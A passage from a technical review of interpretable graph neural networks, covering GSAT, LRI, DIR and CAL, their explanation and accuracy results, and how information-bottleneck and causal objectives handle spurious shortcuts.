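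During training, the rate r starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data) until it reaches its final value, so the network at first receives nearly all of each graph. The final value was 0.5 for Mutag and BA-2Motifs. At that rate, the penalty is 0.69 nats for an edge that is certain to be deleted or certain to be kept, and the keep probabilities of irrelevant edges settle near 0.5.

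### Explanation scores

Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with three post-hoc methods and two rationale networks. The rationale networks were DIR and IB-subgraph, the 2020 method of Yu and colleagues.

Besides BA-2Motifs, Mutag and the handwritten digits, the GSAT experiments used Spurious-Motif, a set of synthetic graphs in three classes. Each graph joins a motif (a ring, a house or a crane) to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif determines the label, but in the training data each motif is paired with one particular base in a fraction b of the graphs. A model can therefore use the base as a shortcut to the label, and b sets how strong that shortcut is. In the test data, motifs and bases are paired at random.

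The table gives average explanation AUCs with standard deviations. The backbone is GIN unless the table lists PNA, and GSAT* is the version that starts from a pretrained network.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | Digits | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
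| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 | 72.1 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 7.0 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 51.2 ± 5.1 | 57.3 ± 14.4 | 47.3 ± 13.4 |
| DIR | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 32.4 ± 9.4 | 78.2 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 3.7 |
| GSAT | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |
| GSAT* | 97.4 ± 1.8 | 97.8 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.6 | 83.6 ± 2.6 |
| GSAT, PNA | 93.8 ± 3.9 | 99.1 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 2.2 | 88.7 ± 2.4 |
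| GSAT*, PNA | 89.0 ± 4.9 | 96.2 ± 2.1 | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 90.6 ± 1.5 | 89.5 ± 1.8 |

GSAT's advantage is largest on Mutag and the digits. Its small deviations on the first three datasets matter as much as its averages, because a chemist who trains one network needs that network to find the right atoms. On Spurious-Motif, GSAT with GIN has no clear lead. At b = 0.9 it ties with PGExplainer, and at b = 0.7, which the table omits, DIR scored 77.7 and GSAT 74.1. Pretraining or the PNA backbone gives much better results there.

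The comparison put IB-subgraph at a disadvantage and GNNExplainer at an advantage. IB-subgraph needed about 40 hours for 100 epochs on Spurious-Motif and 150 hours on MolHIV, where GSAT needed about 15 minutes, so Miao and colleagues could tune IB-subgraph only a little and ran it five times instead of ten. They tuned GNNExplainer on the explanation AUC itself, which is possible only when the correct rationales are known. Even the scores that Luo and colleagues had published for PGExplainer with a selected pretrained network, such as 92.6 on BA-2Motifs, were well below GSAT's.

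A separate comparison with DIR used DIR's backbone and measured the share of the five top-ranked edges that belong to the motif. At b = 0.9 the share was 42 per cent for GSAT, 19 per cent for DIR and 7 per cent for GNNExplainer. GSAT did best, but more than half of its top five edges were still outside the motif.

Miao and colleagues also tested GSAT on rationales made of several pieces, using graphs with two or three house motifs, where the number of houses determined the label. In the examples they show, GSAT gave high weights to all the houses, but they report no scores for this test.

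### What randomness and the penalty each contribute

Miao and colleagues removed parts of GSAT one at a time and tested each version on Spurious-Motif. The version without randomness uses p itself as the weight of each edge.

| Explanation AUC | GIN, b = 0.5 | GIN, b = 0.9 | PNA, b = 0.5 | PNA, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 79.8 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 66.0 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
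| No randomness | 59.6 | 55.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 66.2 | 78.7 | 79.9 |

With GIN, using the penalty without randomness works worse than using neither. This makes sense, because the penalty then only pulls the weights towards 0.7, and weakening a message by a constant factor removes no information. With PNA the differences are much smaller, and at b = 0.5 all four versions are within 5 points of each other. The deviations for the reduced versions reach 14 points, so some of these differences could be noise.

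The penalty had less effect on accuracy. With GIN at b = 0.9, GSAT labelled 44.2 per cent of the graphs correctly with the penalty and 49.8 per cent without it, and both figures varied by more than 5 points between runs. Randomness mattered more, at least with PNA, where GSAT reached 57.0 per cent and the version with the penalty but no randomness reached 39.6 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent of random guessing.

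The GSAT paper also tests an L1 penalty in place of the KL penalty. The L1 penalty sums the edge weights, so it favours small rationales. The KL penalty did consistently better on Spurious-Motif, even after L1 coefficients from 0.00001 to 1 were tried.

The choice of r matters for a similar reason. The best results usually came from values between 0.5 and 0.9. Near 0, the scores often fell or became less stable. At r = 0.1, keeping an edge with certainty adds 2.30 nats to the KL penalty, while deleting it adds only 0.11, so the penalty acts as a size penalty and falls most heavily on the important edges.

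### Starting from a trained network

GSAT* first trains the backbone in the ordinary way on whole graphs. It then initializes the shared network with those weights and continues training with the GSAT loss.

With GIN on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, this raised the explanation AUC, which measures how well the network ranks the motif's edges, from 72.0 to 83.6. But accuracy fell from 44.2 to 39.7 per cent, close to plain GIN's 38.6. With PNA, accuracy rose from 57.0 to 61.5 per cent, about the same as plain PNA's 61.4. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT* had a slightly lower explanation AUC than GSAT.

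Miao and colleagues describe GSAT* as a way to interpret a pretrained network, but it does so only loosely, because it continues to train the network and so changes its weights.

### Learnable randomness for molecules in three dimensions

A graph of a molecule's bonds doesn't include the atoms' positions in space. *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022) extended GSAT to point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates, such as the atoms of a molecule or the amino acids of a protein. Its method, learnable randomness injection (LRI), joins each point to its nearest neighbours and adds randomness to the points in one of two ways.

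LRI-Bernoulli randomly deletes whole points along with their edges, keeping each point v with probability p. The loss is the same as in GSAT but sums over points instead of edges, with a fixed rate of 0.5 or 0.7. A high p means that the label depends on whether the point is present.

LRI-Gaussian keeps every point but moves it at random. For each point, the selector outputs a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far and in which directions the point may move. The model draws a shift from a Gaussian with that covariance, adds it to the coordinates and predicts from the result. The loss is

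cross-entropy + β Σ over points of KL( N(0, Σᵥ) ‖ N(0, σI) )

where σI is a reference covariance, equal in all directions. The penalty pulls every point towards the reference amount of noise, and the classification loss reduces the noise on points whose position matters. The determinant of Σᵥ, a measure of the volume in which the point moves, gives the ranking, with the smallest values ranked as most important.

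In LRI-Bernoulli, the penalty for keeping a point with certainty is at most 0.69 nats. In LRI-Gaussian, the penalty grows without limit as the variance of a point's position approaches zero, so every point keeps some noise. If the reference variance is 1 and a point has the same variance s in every direction, the penalty is 1.5(s − 1 − log s), which is 2.1 nats for s = 0.1 and 5.4 nats for s = 0.01.

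LRI-Gaussian also rebuilds the nearest-neighbour graph from the shifted points, because the original edges would reveal the original distances to the predictor and undo the noise. Choosing neighbours has no gradient, so the model weights each new edge by a number that falls smoothly with distance. Without this step, the explanation score dropped by up to 49 per cent on a particle-physics dataset and by up to 23 per cent on a molecular one.

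The shape of Σ also contains information about direction. In simulated particle collisions, moving a detector hit along a particle's track should affect the prediction less than moving it sideways. The direction of greatest noise differed from the particle's true direction by 5 to 8 degrees on average, compared with 19 to 39 degrees for a gradient-based method.

Two of the four datasets come from biochemistry. SynMol has 8,663 molecules, and a molecule is positive if it contains both a carbonyl group and a certain alkane group. With three backbones, LRI-Gaussian reached explanation AUCs of 99.0, 95.4 and 97.3, and LRI-Bernoulli reached 96.0, 91.7 and 90.6. The best of the five other methods scored 82.0, 87.2 and 90.0. The label follows a rule the developers chose, so SynMol has the same weakness as other synthetic tests. Every network predicted the label with an AUC of about 98 or higher.

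PLBind is a more realistic dataset of 10,891 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. The network predicts whether each pair binds tightly, with a dissociation constant below 10 nanomolar. The correct rationale is the set of amino acids in the binding site, about 132 of the 340 in an average protein. LRI-Bernoulli had explanation AUCs of only 55.5, 59.5 and 57.1 across three backbones, close to the 50 of a random ranking, and two other methods did marginally better on one backbone each. But between 68 and 73 per cent of its 20 top-ranked amino acids were in the binding site, compared with 45 per cent for random choice and 61 per cent for the best other method.

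Miao, Luo and colleagues suggest that only part of the binding site determines how tightly a molecule binds. That would explain why the top of the ranking is good and the rest is not, but so would the network relying on other features of the protein, and we can't tell from the annotations which explanation is right. LRI-Gaussian had a lower AUC than LRI-Bernoulli with all three backbones, which suggests that for this task the presence of certain amino acids matters more than their exact positions.

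*Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (2024) reran both forms of LRI. In one of its comparisons, across three backbones, their prediction scores were all within 0.6 points of those from ordinary training. This supports the original finding that the added randomness does not reduce accuracy much, and it shows no sign of a large gain.

### Reproductions and revisions since 2025

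GSAT's explanation scores on simple datasets have held up. In 2026, Tai and colleagues retrained GSAT with a GIN backbone and compared it with three other rationale networks that used the same backbone: SMGNN, which penalises the total weight of the mask; CAL, a causal method; and an attention method with no penalty. They used the two familiar datasets as well as 3MR and Benzene, in which the rationales are a ring of three atoms and a benzene ring, respectively.

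| Explanation AUC | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 99.3 | 98.4 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
| SMGNN | 99.3 | 97.0 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| CAL | 98.6 | 96.3 | 77.6 | 96.4 |
| Attention without a penalty | 99.3 | 97.3 | 83.5 | 91.7 |

GSAT still has the best or equal-best average on all four datasets, but its lead is far smaller than in 2022. On BA-2Motifs, even a method with no penalty does just as well, so that dataset is no longer useful for telling good methods from mediocre ones. GSAT leads every other method by several points only on Benzene.

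GSAT's masks are also large. Its sparsity score (lower means a smaller mask) was 44 per cent on Mutag and 74 per cent on BA-2Motifs. SMGNN scored 20 per cent on Mutag with almost the same AUC. GSAT's penalty should produce large masks, since irrelevant edges settle near r.

The accuracy results on Spurious-Motif have held up less well. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, trained GSAT with the standard settings and the LE backbone, which is apparently the one DIR uses. It labelled 42.6, 45.8 and 41.3 per cent of the graphs correctly at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With DIR's backbone, Miao and colleagues had reported 53.3, 56.5 and 53.1 per cent for GSAT and 45.5, 43.4 and 39.9 per cent for DIR. If the backbones are the same, the new results put GSAT about level with DIR in accuracy, not clearly ahead. Cai and colleagues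 averaged four runs, so their figures are less certain than the ten-run averages of 2022, but that alone can't explain a gap of 11 or 12 points.

Cai and colleagues propose running GSAT's selector repeatedly. Each pass receives the graph as weighted by the previous one, and the new weights multiply the old ones, so an edge's weight can only fall. With GIN at b = 0.9, the explanation AUC rose from 72.0 to 80.5 without further training. Replacing the weights at each pass instead of multiplying them gave no consistent gain. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the GSAT baseline for GIN matches the 2022 figures to the second decimal place, including the deviations. Cai and colleagues probably copied it, and the networks they applied repeated passes to may have been better or worse than that baseline to begin with.

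They also claim that GSAT's original loss works poorly for fine-tuning within this scheme, and propose a loss that rewards weights that stay consistent from pass to pass. Their results are mixed. With PNA, the new loss gave higher accuracy at all three levels of b, but the original loss gave higher explanation AUC at all three, for example 84.6 compared with 81.1 at b = 0.9.

Other researchers have changed the penalty. Obadic, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *i-WiViG*, applied GSAT to graphs made from photographs, whose nodes are patches of the image. The edge weights clustered around 0.5 with little variation, so the mask did not remove the many redundant edges in such graphs. They replaced the KL penalty with two terms:

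λ₁ Σ w(1 − w) + λ₂ Σ (w − B)²

Here w is the weight of an edge. The first term pushes weights toward 0 or 1, and the second keeps them near a budget B. For classification they set λ₁ to 0.01, λ₂ to 0.1 and B to 0.7. The second term then dominates, and the penalty on a single edge is lowest at a weight of 0.72, close to where GSAT's penalty is lowest with r = 0.7. Any split into weights near 0 and near 1 must therefore come mostly from the classification loss.

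Even papers that use GSAT only as a baseline do not always use the same loss. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) adapted the original code, with random noise and a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.1 during training, and p itself at prediction time. It lists the penalty as the binary cross-entropy between the mask and 1 − r, with r = 0.7. Read in the usual order, that expression is lowest at p = 0.3, so irrelevant edges would settle near 0.3 instead of 0.7. Raising an edge from there to 0.95 would add 1.50 nats to the penalty, compared with 0.20 for raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 in the original. Scores for "GSAT" in different papers can therefore come from noticeably different methods.

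## Does the bottleneck keep shortcuts out of the rationale?

In the earlier worked example, the background was unrelated to the label, so selecting it could only lower the score. A shortcut is harder to exclude because it carries information about the label in the training data, and the objective rewards that information like any other. Whether the bottleneck still favors the real cause over the shortcut depends on the process that generated the data.

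### The causal picture

Papers on this question usually describe the data with a causal diagram. The version in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DIR, divides every graph G into a causal part C and a remaining part S:

C → Y

C → G ← S

C ⇠⇢ S

The graph consists of C and S, and C alone determines the label Y. The dashed link covers three possibilities: C and S are independent, C influences S, or some outside factor influences both. In a molecule, C might be a functional group and S the carbon skeleton it is attached to. If a laboratory makes most of its nitro compounds from one skeleton, the skeleton will predict whatever the nitro group causes.

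In this picture, S gives no further information about the label once C is known. When C is unknown, S predicts the label through the path S ← C → Y, but only as long as the link between C and S holds. An environment is a part or source of the data with its own version of that link.

The picture assumes that a selector can separate C from S. Wu and colleagues give a case where it can't. Suppose the label depends on the type of motif, and each graph contains several houses joined into a ring. If the ring shape is correlated with the label, it is a shortcut, but any set of edges that contains the ring shape also contains parts of the houses.

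### Spurious-Motif in detail

The Spurious-Motif dataset follows this diagram, with the motif as C and the base as S. In training, each motif gets its matching base with probability b and each of the other two bases with probability (1 − b)/2. A network that uses only the base therefore classifies a fraction b of the training graphs correctly, but only a third of the test graphs. At b = 1/3 the base carries no information about the label, so there is no shortcut. It carries 0.09 bits at b = 0.5, 0.40 bits at b = 0.7 and 1.02 bits at b = 0.9, compared with 1.58 bits for the motif.

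The dataset has 9,000 training graphs, 3,000 validation graphs and 6,000 test graphs. The node features are random, so only the structure helps predict the label. Wu and colleagues used the validation graphs, which have no shortcut, to decide when to stop training. A developer whose data all contain the shortcut could not do this.

The test graphs are also much larger than the training graphs, averaging 89 nodes compared with 25. Wu and colleagues added large bases to widen the gap between training and testing, but this makes the results hard to interpret. Ordinary training reached 43.0 per cent accuracy with no shortcut and 33.6 per cent at b = 0.9, which is about what guessing would give. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and most of the errors occurred even without it.

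*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the causal method CIGA, reports the same pattern with higher scores. Ordinary training scored 59.5 per cent with no shortcut and 49.6 per cent at b = 0.9, but 88.7 per cent on randomly shuffled data, where training and test graphs are alike. The change in graph size seems to lower the score more than the shortcut does.

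### GSAT's guarantee and its proof

The claim that GSAT removes shortcuts rests on Theorem 4.1 of Miao and colleagues. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph G\* such that

Y = f(G\*) + ε

where f is an invertible function and the noise ε is independent of the graph. Then, for any β from 0 to 1, selecting G\* maximises the bottleneck objective.

The proof rearranges the objective. Write R for the rationale. What R holds about the graph is either about the label or not, so

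I(R;G) = I(R;Y) + I(R;G|Y)

and the score I(R;Y) − β I(R;G) becomes

(1 − β) I(R;Y) − β I(R;G|Y)

Because R comes from the graph, its information about the label is whatever the whole graph has minus whatever R misses: I(R;Y) = I(G;Y) − I(G;Y|R). Substituting this gives

(1 − β) I(G;Y) − (1 − β) I(G;Y|R) − β I(G;R|Y)

The leading term depends only on the data. Of the other two terms, one penalizes label information that R misses, and the other penalizes anything in R that the label does not account for. Neither penalty can be negative, so a rationale that makes both zero is optimal.

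Miao and colleagues argue that G\* is such a rationale. It misses nothing that helps predict the label, because the rest of the label is noise, ε, that is independent of the graph. It contains nothing extra, because it can be recovered from the label and the noise as G\* = f⁻¹(Y − ε).

The argument about the excess has a gap because it computes G\* from the label and the noise together, while the penalty is conditioned on the label alone. Suppose there are two motifs and a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Knowing the label then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the motif, and those bits count as excess. The motif scores 0.53 − β, so when β is above 0.53 it scores lower than selecting nothing, although under the theorem it should score highest for β up to 1. The proof works only if the label by itself identifies the causal subgraph, which rules out nearly all real label noise.

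### When a cause takes several forms

Invertibility is the more serious restriction for chemistry. In Mutag, either an amino or a nitro group can be the annotated reason for a mutagenic label, so the label doesn't reveal which group a molecule contains.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. The causal motif determines a binary label and comes in four equally likely variants, two for each label. No smaller piece of a motif is enough to identify the label. The background has two types, and its type matches the label in 90 per cent of graphs. The table compares selectors that take the same part from every graph.

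| Selection | Bits about the label | Bits about the graph | Score | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 − β | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Motif | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2.469 | 1 − 2.469β | 0.75 | −0.23 |

The motif scores highest at low β, but the background overtakes it once β exceeds 0.469, and above 0.531 selecting nothing scores higher than both. The background overtakes the motif because the objective penalizes the motif's second bit, which identifies the variant and is useless for predicting the label. With only one variant per label, the motif would carry 1 bit and score 1 − β, which is more than the background's 0.531 − β at every β.

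The threshold falls as the cause becomes more varied. With eight variants per label instead of two, the background overtakes the motif at β = 0.156. A more reliable shortcut also lowers the threshold, to 0.081 with two variants and a background that agrees with the label 99 per cent of the time.

One remedy is to put accuracy before compression. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, minimise entropy only among predictors whose average error does not exceed a chosen limit. In the illustration, a limit of zero excludes the background, which predicts the wrong label 10 per cent of the time, so the motif is selected. But with noisy labels, the developer has to know roughly how low the error can go to set the limit.

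GSAT's actual loss penalises each edge according to how far its keep probability is from r, so a fragment with four forms gets the same penalty as a fragment with one. In a molecule with 30 bonds, raising the keep probabilities of a five-bond motif from 0.7 to 0.95 adds about 0.03 to the loss, while a prediction from the background alone has a cross-entropy of at least 0.33 nats. So at GSAT's usual settings, the loss favours the motif in this example, for reasons that have little to do with the theorem. The loss also does little to hide the background, because the edges kept in each draw may well be enough for the predictor to distinguish a wheel from a ladder.

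### Fully and partially informative causes

The theorem also requires noise that is independent of the whole graph, including the shortcut. Whether that is realistic depends on a distinction that Ahuja and colleagues drew for data in general and Chen and colleagues carried over to graphs:

- A causal part is fully informative if S adds nothing about the label once C is known. S may depend on C and on the environment. Spurious-Motif is of this kind.
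- It is partially informative if S still adds something, typically because S depends on the label itself, including its errors.

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the difference with handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label during training. In one version, the labels contain deliberate errors, and the colour holds information about the label that the shape lacks. In the other, the shape holds all the available information about the label. They expect the object to be fully informative in most human-labelled images, because people label the object and not the background. The exception is when the object is so blurred that the labeller has to rely on its surroundings.

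For the partially informative case, they give an example in which the bottleneck picks the wrong features. Two causal features are independent coin flips, and the label records whether they differ, with some errors. The shortcut copies that label with a lower error rate. If the error rates are 10 and 5 per cent, the two causes give 0.53 bits of information about the label and add 2 bits to the penalty, while the shortcut gives 0.71 bits and adds 1. The shortcut therefore scores higher than the causes at every β. Below about β = 0.07, selecting the causes along with the shortcut scores higher still, so the shortcut remains in the selection. GSAT's theorem doesn't apply here, because a graph that contains this shortcut also contains information about the noise in the label.

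Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for linear models with fully informative causes, ordinary training generalises to new environments with a bottleneck but fails without one. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment, also fails in this case. In linear regression with partially informative causes, IRM succeeds and the bottleneck alone fails. Small tests matched these results. On a fully informative classification task, the error was 42 per cent for ordinary training, 45 per cent for IRM and zero with the bottleneck. On a partially informative regression task, the squared error was 13.4 for ordinary training, 11.2 for IRM and 13.0 with the bottleneck.

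These proofs require the causal features to cover the same range in training as in testing. Without that overlap, no algorithm can guarantee success on linear classification. For molecules, this suggests that no penalty will help with a functional group that was missing from the training set. IRM also requires each example to be labeled with its environment, and Chen and colleagues point out that graph datasets seldom include these labels.

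Chen and colleagues conclude that the graph bottleneck of Yu and colleagues can offer guarantees only for fully informative causes. The four-variant illustration is fully informative, however, and the bottleneck still fails there at high β. What goes wrong is a second assumption in their framework, that C varies no more than S among graphs with the same label:

H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y)

In the illustration, the motif has 1 bit of variety within each label and the background only 0.469. If the assumption holds and C is fully informative, C scores at least as high as S at every β below 1, because it has at least as much label information and no more excess. But this compares C only with the whole of S. The assumption doesn't rule out a selector picking a small, repetitive piece of S, such as one common ring in an otherwise varied set of skeletons.

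### What GSAT achieves on Spurious-Motif

Spurious-Motif meets the theorem's conditions because each label has one motif and the labels have no errors. The exact objective would therefore select the motif at any β below 1. GSAT's results show how much is lost when training replaces that objective with a loose bound and a small network. The table gives average test accuracies over ten runs (five for IB-subgraph), with standard deviations of 1 to 7 points.

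| Accuracy, per cent | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| GIN with IB-subgraph | 54.4 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| PNA | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 |

Adding GSAT to GIN raises accuracy by 13 points at b = 0.5, but plain PNA, which selects no rationale, is still 15 points better than GIN with GSAT. Adding GSAT to PNA changes almost nothing at b = 0.5 and lowers accuracy by 4 points at b = 0.9. Miao and colleagues call PNA's performance unexpected. In these experiments, switching from GIN to PNA raises accuracy by 23 to 28 points, about twice the largest gain from GSAT.

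The PNA network was deeper than the GIN network and had a different design, so it's unclear from the table which difference mattered. Part of GSAT's gain with GIN may also come from added depth, since GSAT runs the network twice and the edge weights carry information from the first run into the second. A version with neither randomness nor the penalty, which is GIN run twice with ordinary attention, beat plain GIN by 3.5, 6.8 and 3.7 points at the three levels of b. Those averages are noisy, with deviations of 8 to 10 points.

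The penalty helped less as the shortcut got stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it kept shortcuts out. With GIN, it raised accuracy by 5.9 points at b = 0.5, made almost no difference at b = 0.7 and lowered accuracy at b = 0.9. With PNA, the gain shrank from 9.1 points to 6.4 and then 3.1 over the same values of b.

Shortcuts still reduce the accuracy of stronger backbones. PNA also lost 7 points between b = 0.5 and b = 0.9, and Chen and colleagues found that deeper and provably more expressive networks still became less accurate and less stable as the shortcut grew stronger. The PNA results do show that a method tested only on a weak backbone can get credit for improvements that a better network would have made without the method.

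Miao and colleagues tested GSAT only at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, not at b = 1/3, where there is no shortcut to remove. The DIR paper includes b = 1/3, where DIR beat ordinary training by 4.0 points, compared with 5.8, 4.4 and 6.3 points at the three higher levels. Most of DIR's advantage therefore appears even without a shortcut, and the same could be true of GSAT's.

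## How do causal methods separate causes from shortcuts?

Causal methods break the link between shortcut and label during training. If the training examples show the same functional group on many different skeletons, always with the same label, relying on the skeleton raises the network's loss. The information bottleneck only penalizes the information that the rationale retains and leaves the pairing of groups and skeletons as it is in the data. Because the training data don't mark which part of a molecule causes the label, a causal method has to swap whatever part its own selector classifies as the skeleton. If the selector is wrong, the swaps can reinforce the mistake.

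### How DIR trains

DIR, the method of Wu and colleagues, processes each batch of graphs as follows:

1. A graph neural network computes a vector for every node. The score of an edge is the sigmoid of the dot product of its two nodes' vectors.
2. The selector keeps a fixed fraction r of the edges, those with the highest scores, as the rationale. The remaining edges form the complement.
3. The method stores the complements and pairs each rationale with complements from other graphs.
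4. Another network encodes rationales and complements separately. One classifier then scores the labels from the rationale, and a different one scores them from the complement.
5. For each pair, the model multiplies the rationale's score for a label by the sigmoid of the complement's score for that label. It compares the result with the label of the graph that supplied the rationale.
6. For each complement, the model averages the loss over the rationales in the batch. Training minimises the mean of these averages, called risks, plus λ times their variance.

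Once training is complete, the prediction comes from the rationale classifier alone.

The complement classifier learns to predict a graph's label from its complement, and its loss updates only its own weights. It therefore picks up any shortcut in the complement without affecting the rest of the network. Step 5 uses its scores to reweight the examples. Suppose a graph contains a house, and the rationale's scores for ring, house and crane are 1, 1.5 and 1. Alone, these scores give "house" a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.79 nats. If the rationale is paired with a tree, which the complement classifier associates with houses, the complement's scores might be −2, 2 and −2. The probability then rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. If it is paired with a wheel, which the classifier associates with cranes, the complement's scores might be −2, −2 and 2. The probability then falls to 0.25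 and the loss rises to 1.38.

Graphs that contradict the shortcut thus influence the rationale classifier more than graphs that the shortcut already explains. This works as intended only when the rationale's scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a factor below 1 moves it up towards zero, which makes that label more likely instead of less.

### What the variance term does

Suppose a model has risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 with three different complements, so its mean risk is 0.4 and the variance is 0.08. Another model has a risk of 0.45 with every complement, so its mean is worse but its variance is zero. With λ = 1, the mean plus λ times the variance is 0.48 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so the second has the lower training objective. The objective penalizes variance because a model whose loss depends on the complement is probably using the complement to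 predict.

The steady model has the lower total only if λ exceeds 0.625. On Spurious-Motif, a synthetic test that attaches motifs to misleading bases, Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.01. At that value, the uneven model would total 0.4008 and the steady model 0.45, so the uneven model would win. Across their four datasets, λ ranged from 0.0001 to 100, so the strength of the invariance requirement depends heavily on tuning. A developer without shortcut-free data would have little to tune λ on.

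Wu and colleagues prove that the true rule linking cause and label minimises both the mean and the variance if the shortcut does not influence the cause. To show that no other rule does so, they assume that exactly one part of the graph qualifies as the cause. They acknowledge that several parts may qualify in practice, and suggest taking the smallest. Finding the smallest takes too much computation for large graphs, so they fix the size of the rationale in advance.

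The fixed size lets part of the shortcut reach the predictor on their own dataset, Spurious-Motif. They kept 25 per cent of the edges, which is about 9 of the 35 in an average training graph and 33 of the 131 in an average test graph. A house has only 6 edges, so even a perfect selector would also pass on at least 3 edges of the base, which is the shortcut, in an average training graph with a house, and at least 27 in an average test graph.

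### How well DIR does on Spurious-Motif

The strength of the shortcut is b, the share of training graphs in which a motif has its matching base. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33 per cent.

| Accuracy, per cent | b = 1/3 (no shortcut) | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| IRM | 42.3 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 35.1 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
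| DIR | 47.0 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

At b = 0.9, the swaps and the reweighting together add 3.5 points to the score from ordinary training, and the variance term adds another 2.8. At the other levels, the variance term adds between 0.7 and 1.7 points, in most cases less than the variation between runs. The final score of 39.9 per cent is only 7 points above guessing.

IRM looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment. In this comparison, Wu and colleagues used random groups of graphs as the environments. The shortcut is equally strong in every random group, so a classifier that uses it satisfies IRM's requirement, and IRM has no basis for rejecting it.

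DIR's rationales are also poor. Of its five top-ranked edges, 26 per cent belonged to the motif when there was no shortcut and 19 per cent, or about one edge in five, at b = 0.9. An ordinary attention network scored 18 and 13 per cent. Random edges would score about 5 per cent on graphs of the size used for testing, so DIR does better than chance.

Wu and colleagues also measured the complement classifier's confidence at b = 0.9, where lower scores mean more confidence. It scored 0.53, compared with 1.10 for a uniform guess and 0.39 for a calibrated classifier that knew the base. The complement therefore carried information about the label, as it should if it contains the base. But a complement containing most of the motif would give the same result, and the top-five scores suggest that the complement often did contain most of it.

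### DIR against GSAT

GSAT uses neither swaps nor a causal diagram. Miao and colleagues compared it with DIR on Spurious-Motif, using DIR's backbone. The last three columns of the table give the share of the five top-ranked edges that belong to the motif.

| Method | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Top five, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 26 | 25 | 19 |
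| GSAT | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 52 | 50 | 42 |
| GSAT*, pretrained | 43.3 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 53 | 51 | 52 |

GSAT leads DIR by 13 points of accuracy at b = 0.9, and its rationales contain twice as many correct edges. But Miao and colleagues took the DIR figures from Wu and colleagues' published results, so they tuned only GSAT for this comparison. Cai and colleagues got a lower score when they retrained GSAT in 2026, which reduces the lead at b = 0.9 to about one point.

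Miao and colleagues also ran DIR themselves with a GIN backbone and tuned it extensively. It reached 45.5, 41.1 and 37.6 per cent at the three levels. GSAT was 7 to 8 points ahead at every level, and at the highest level DIR was no better than GIN without a rationale.

Pretrained GSAT scores highest in the table on edge selection but predicts less accurately than DIR at b = 0.5 and 0.7, perhaps because its mask still passes the base graph to the predictor or because the predictor learned little about the motif.

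### Swapping contexts inside the network

CAL, short for causal attention learning, moves the swap from the predictions to the vectors. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, train two small networks to score every node and every edge. The scores are soft, so an edge that counts 0.8 towards the rationale counts 0.2 towards the complement. Two separate layers encode the weighted graphs into one vector for the rationale and one for the complement. The model then adds the rationale's vector to the complement's vector from a randomly chosen graph. The loss has three terms:

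cross-entropy(rationale) + λ₁ KL(uniform ‖ prediction from the complement) + λ₂ cross-entropy(rationale + another graph's complement)

The last term implements what causal theory calls the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

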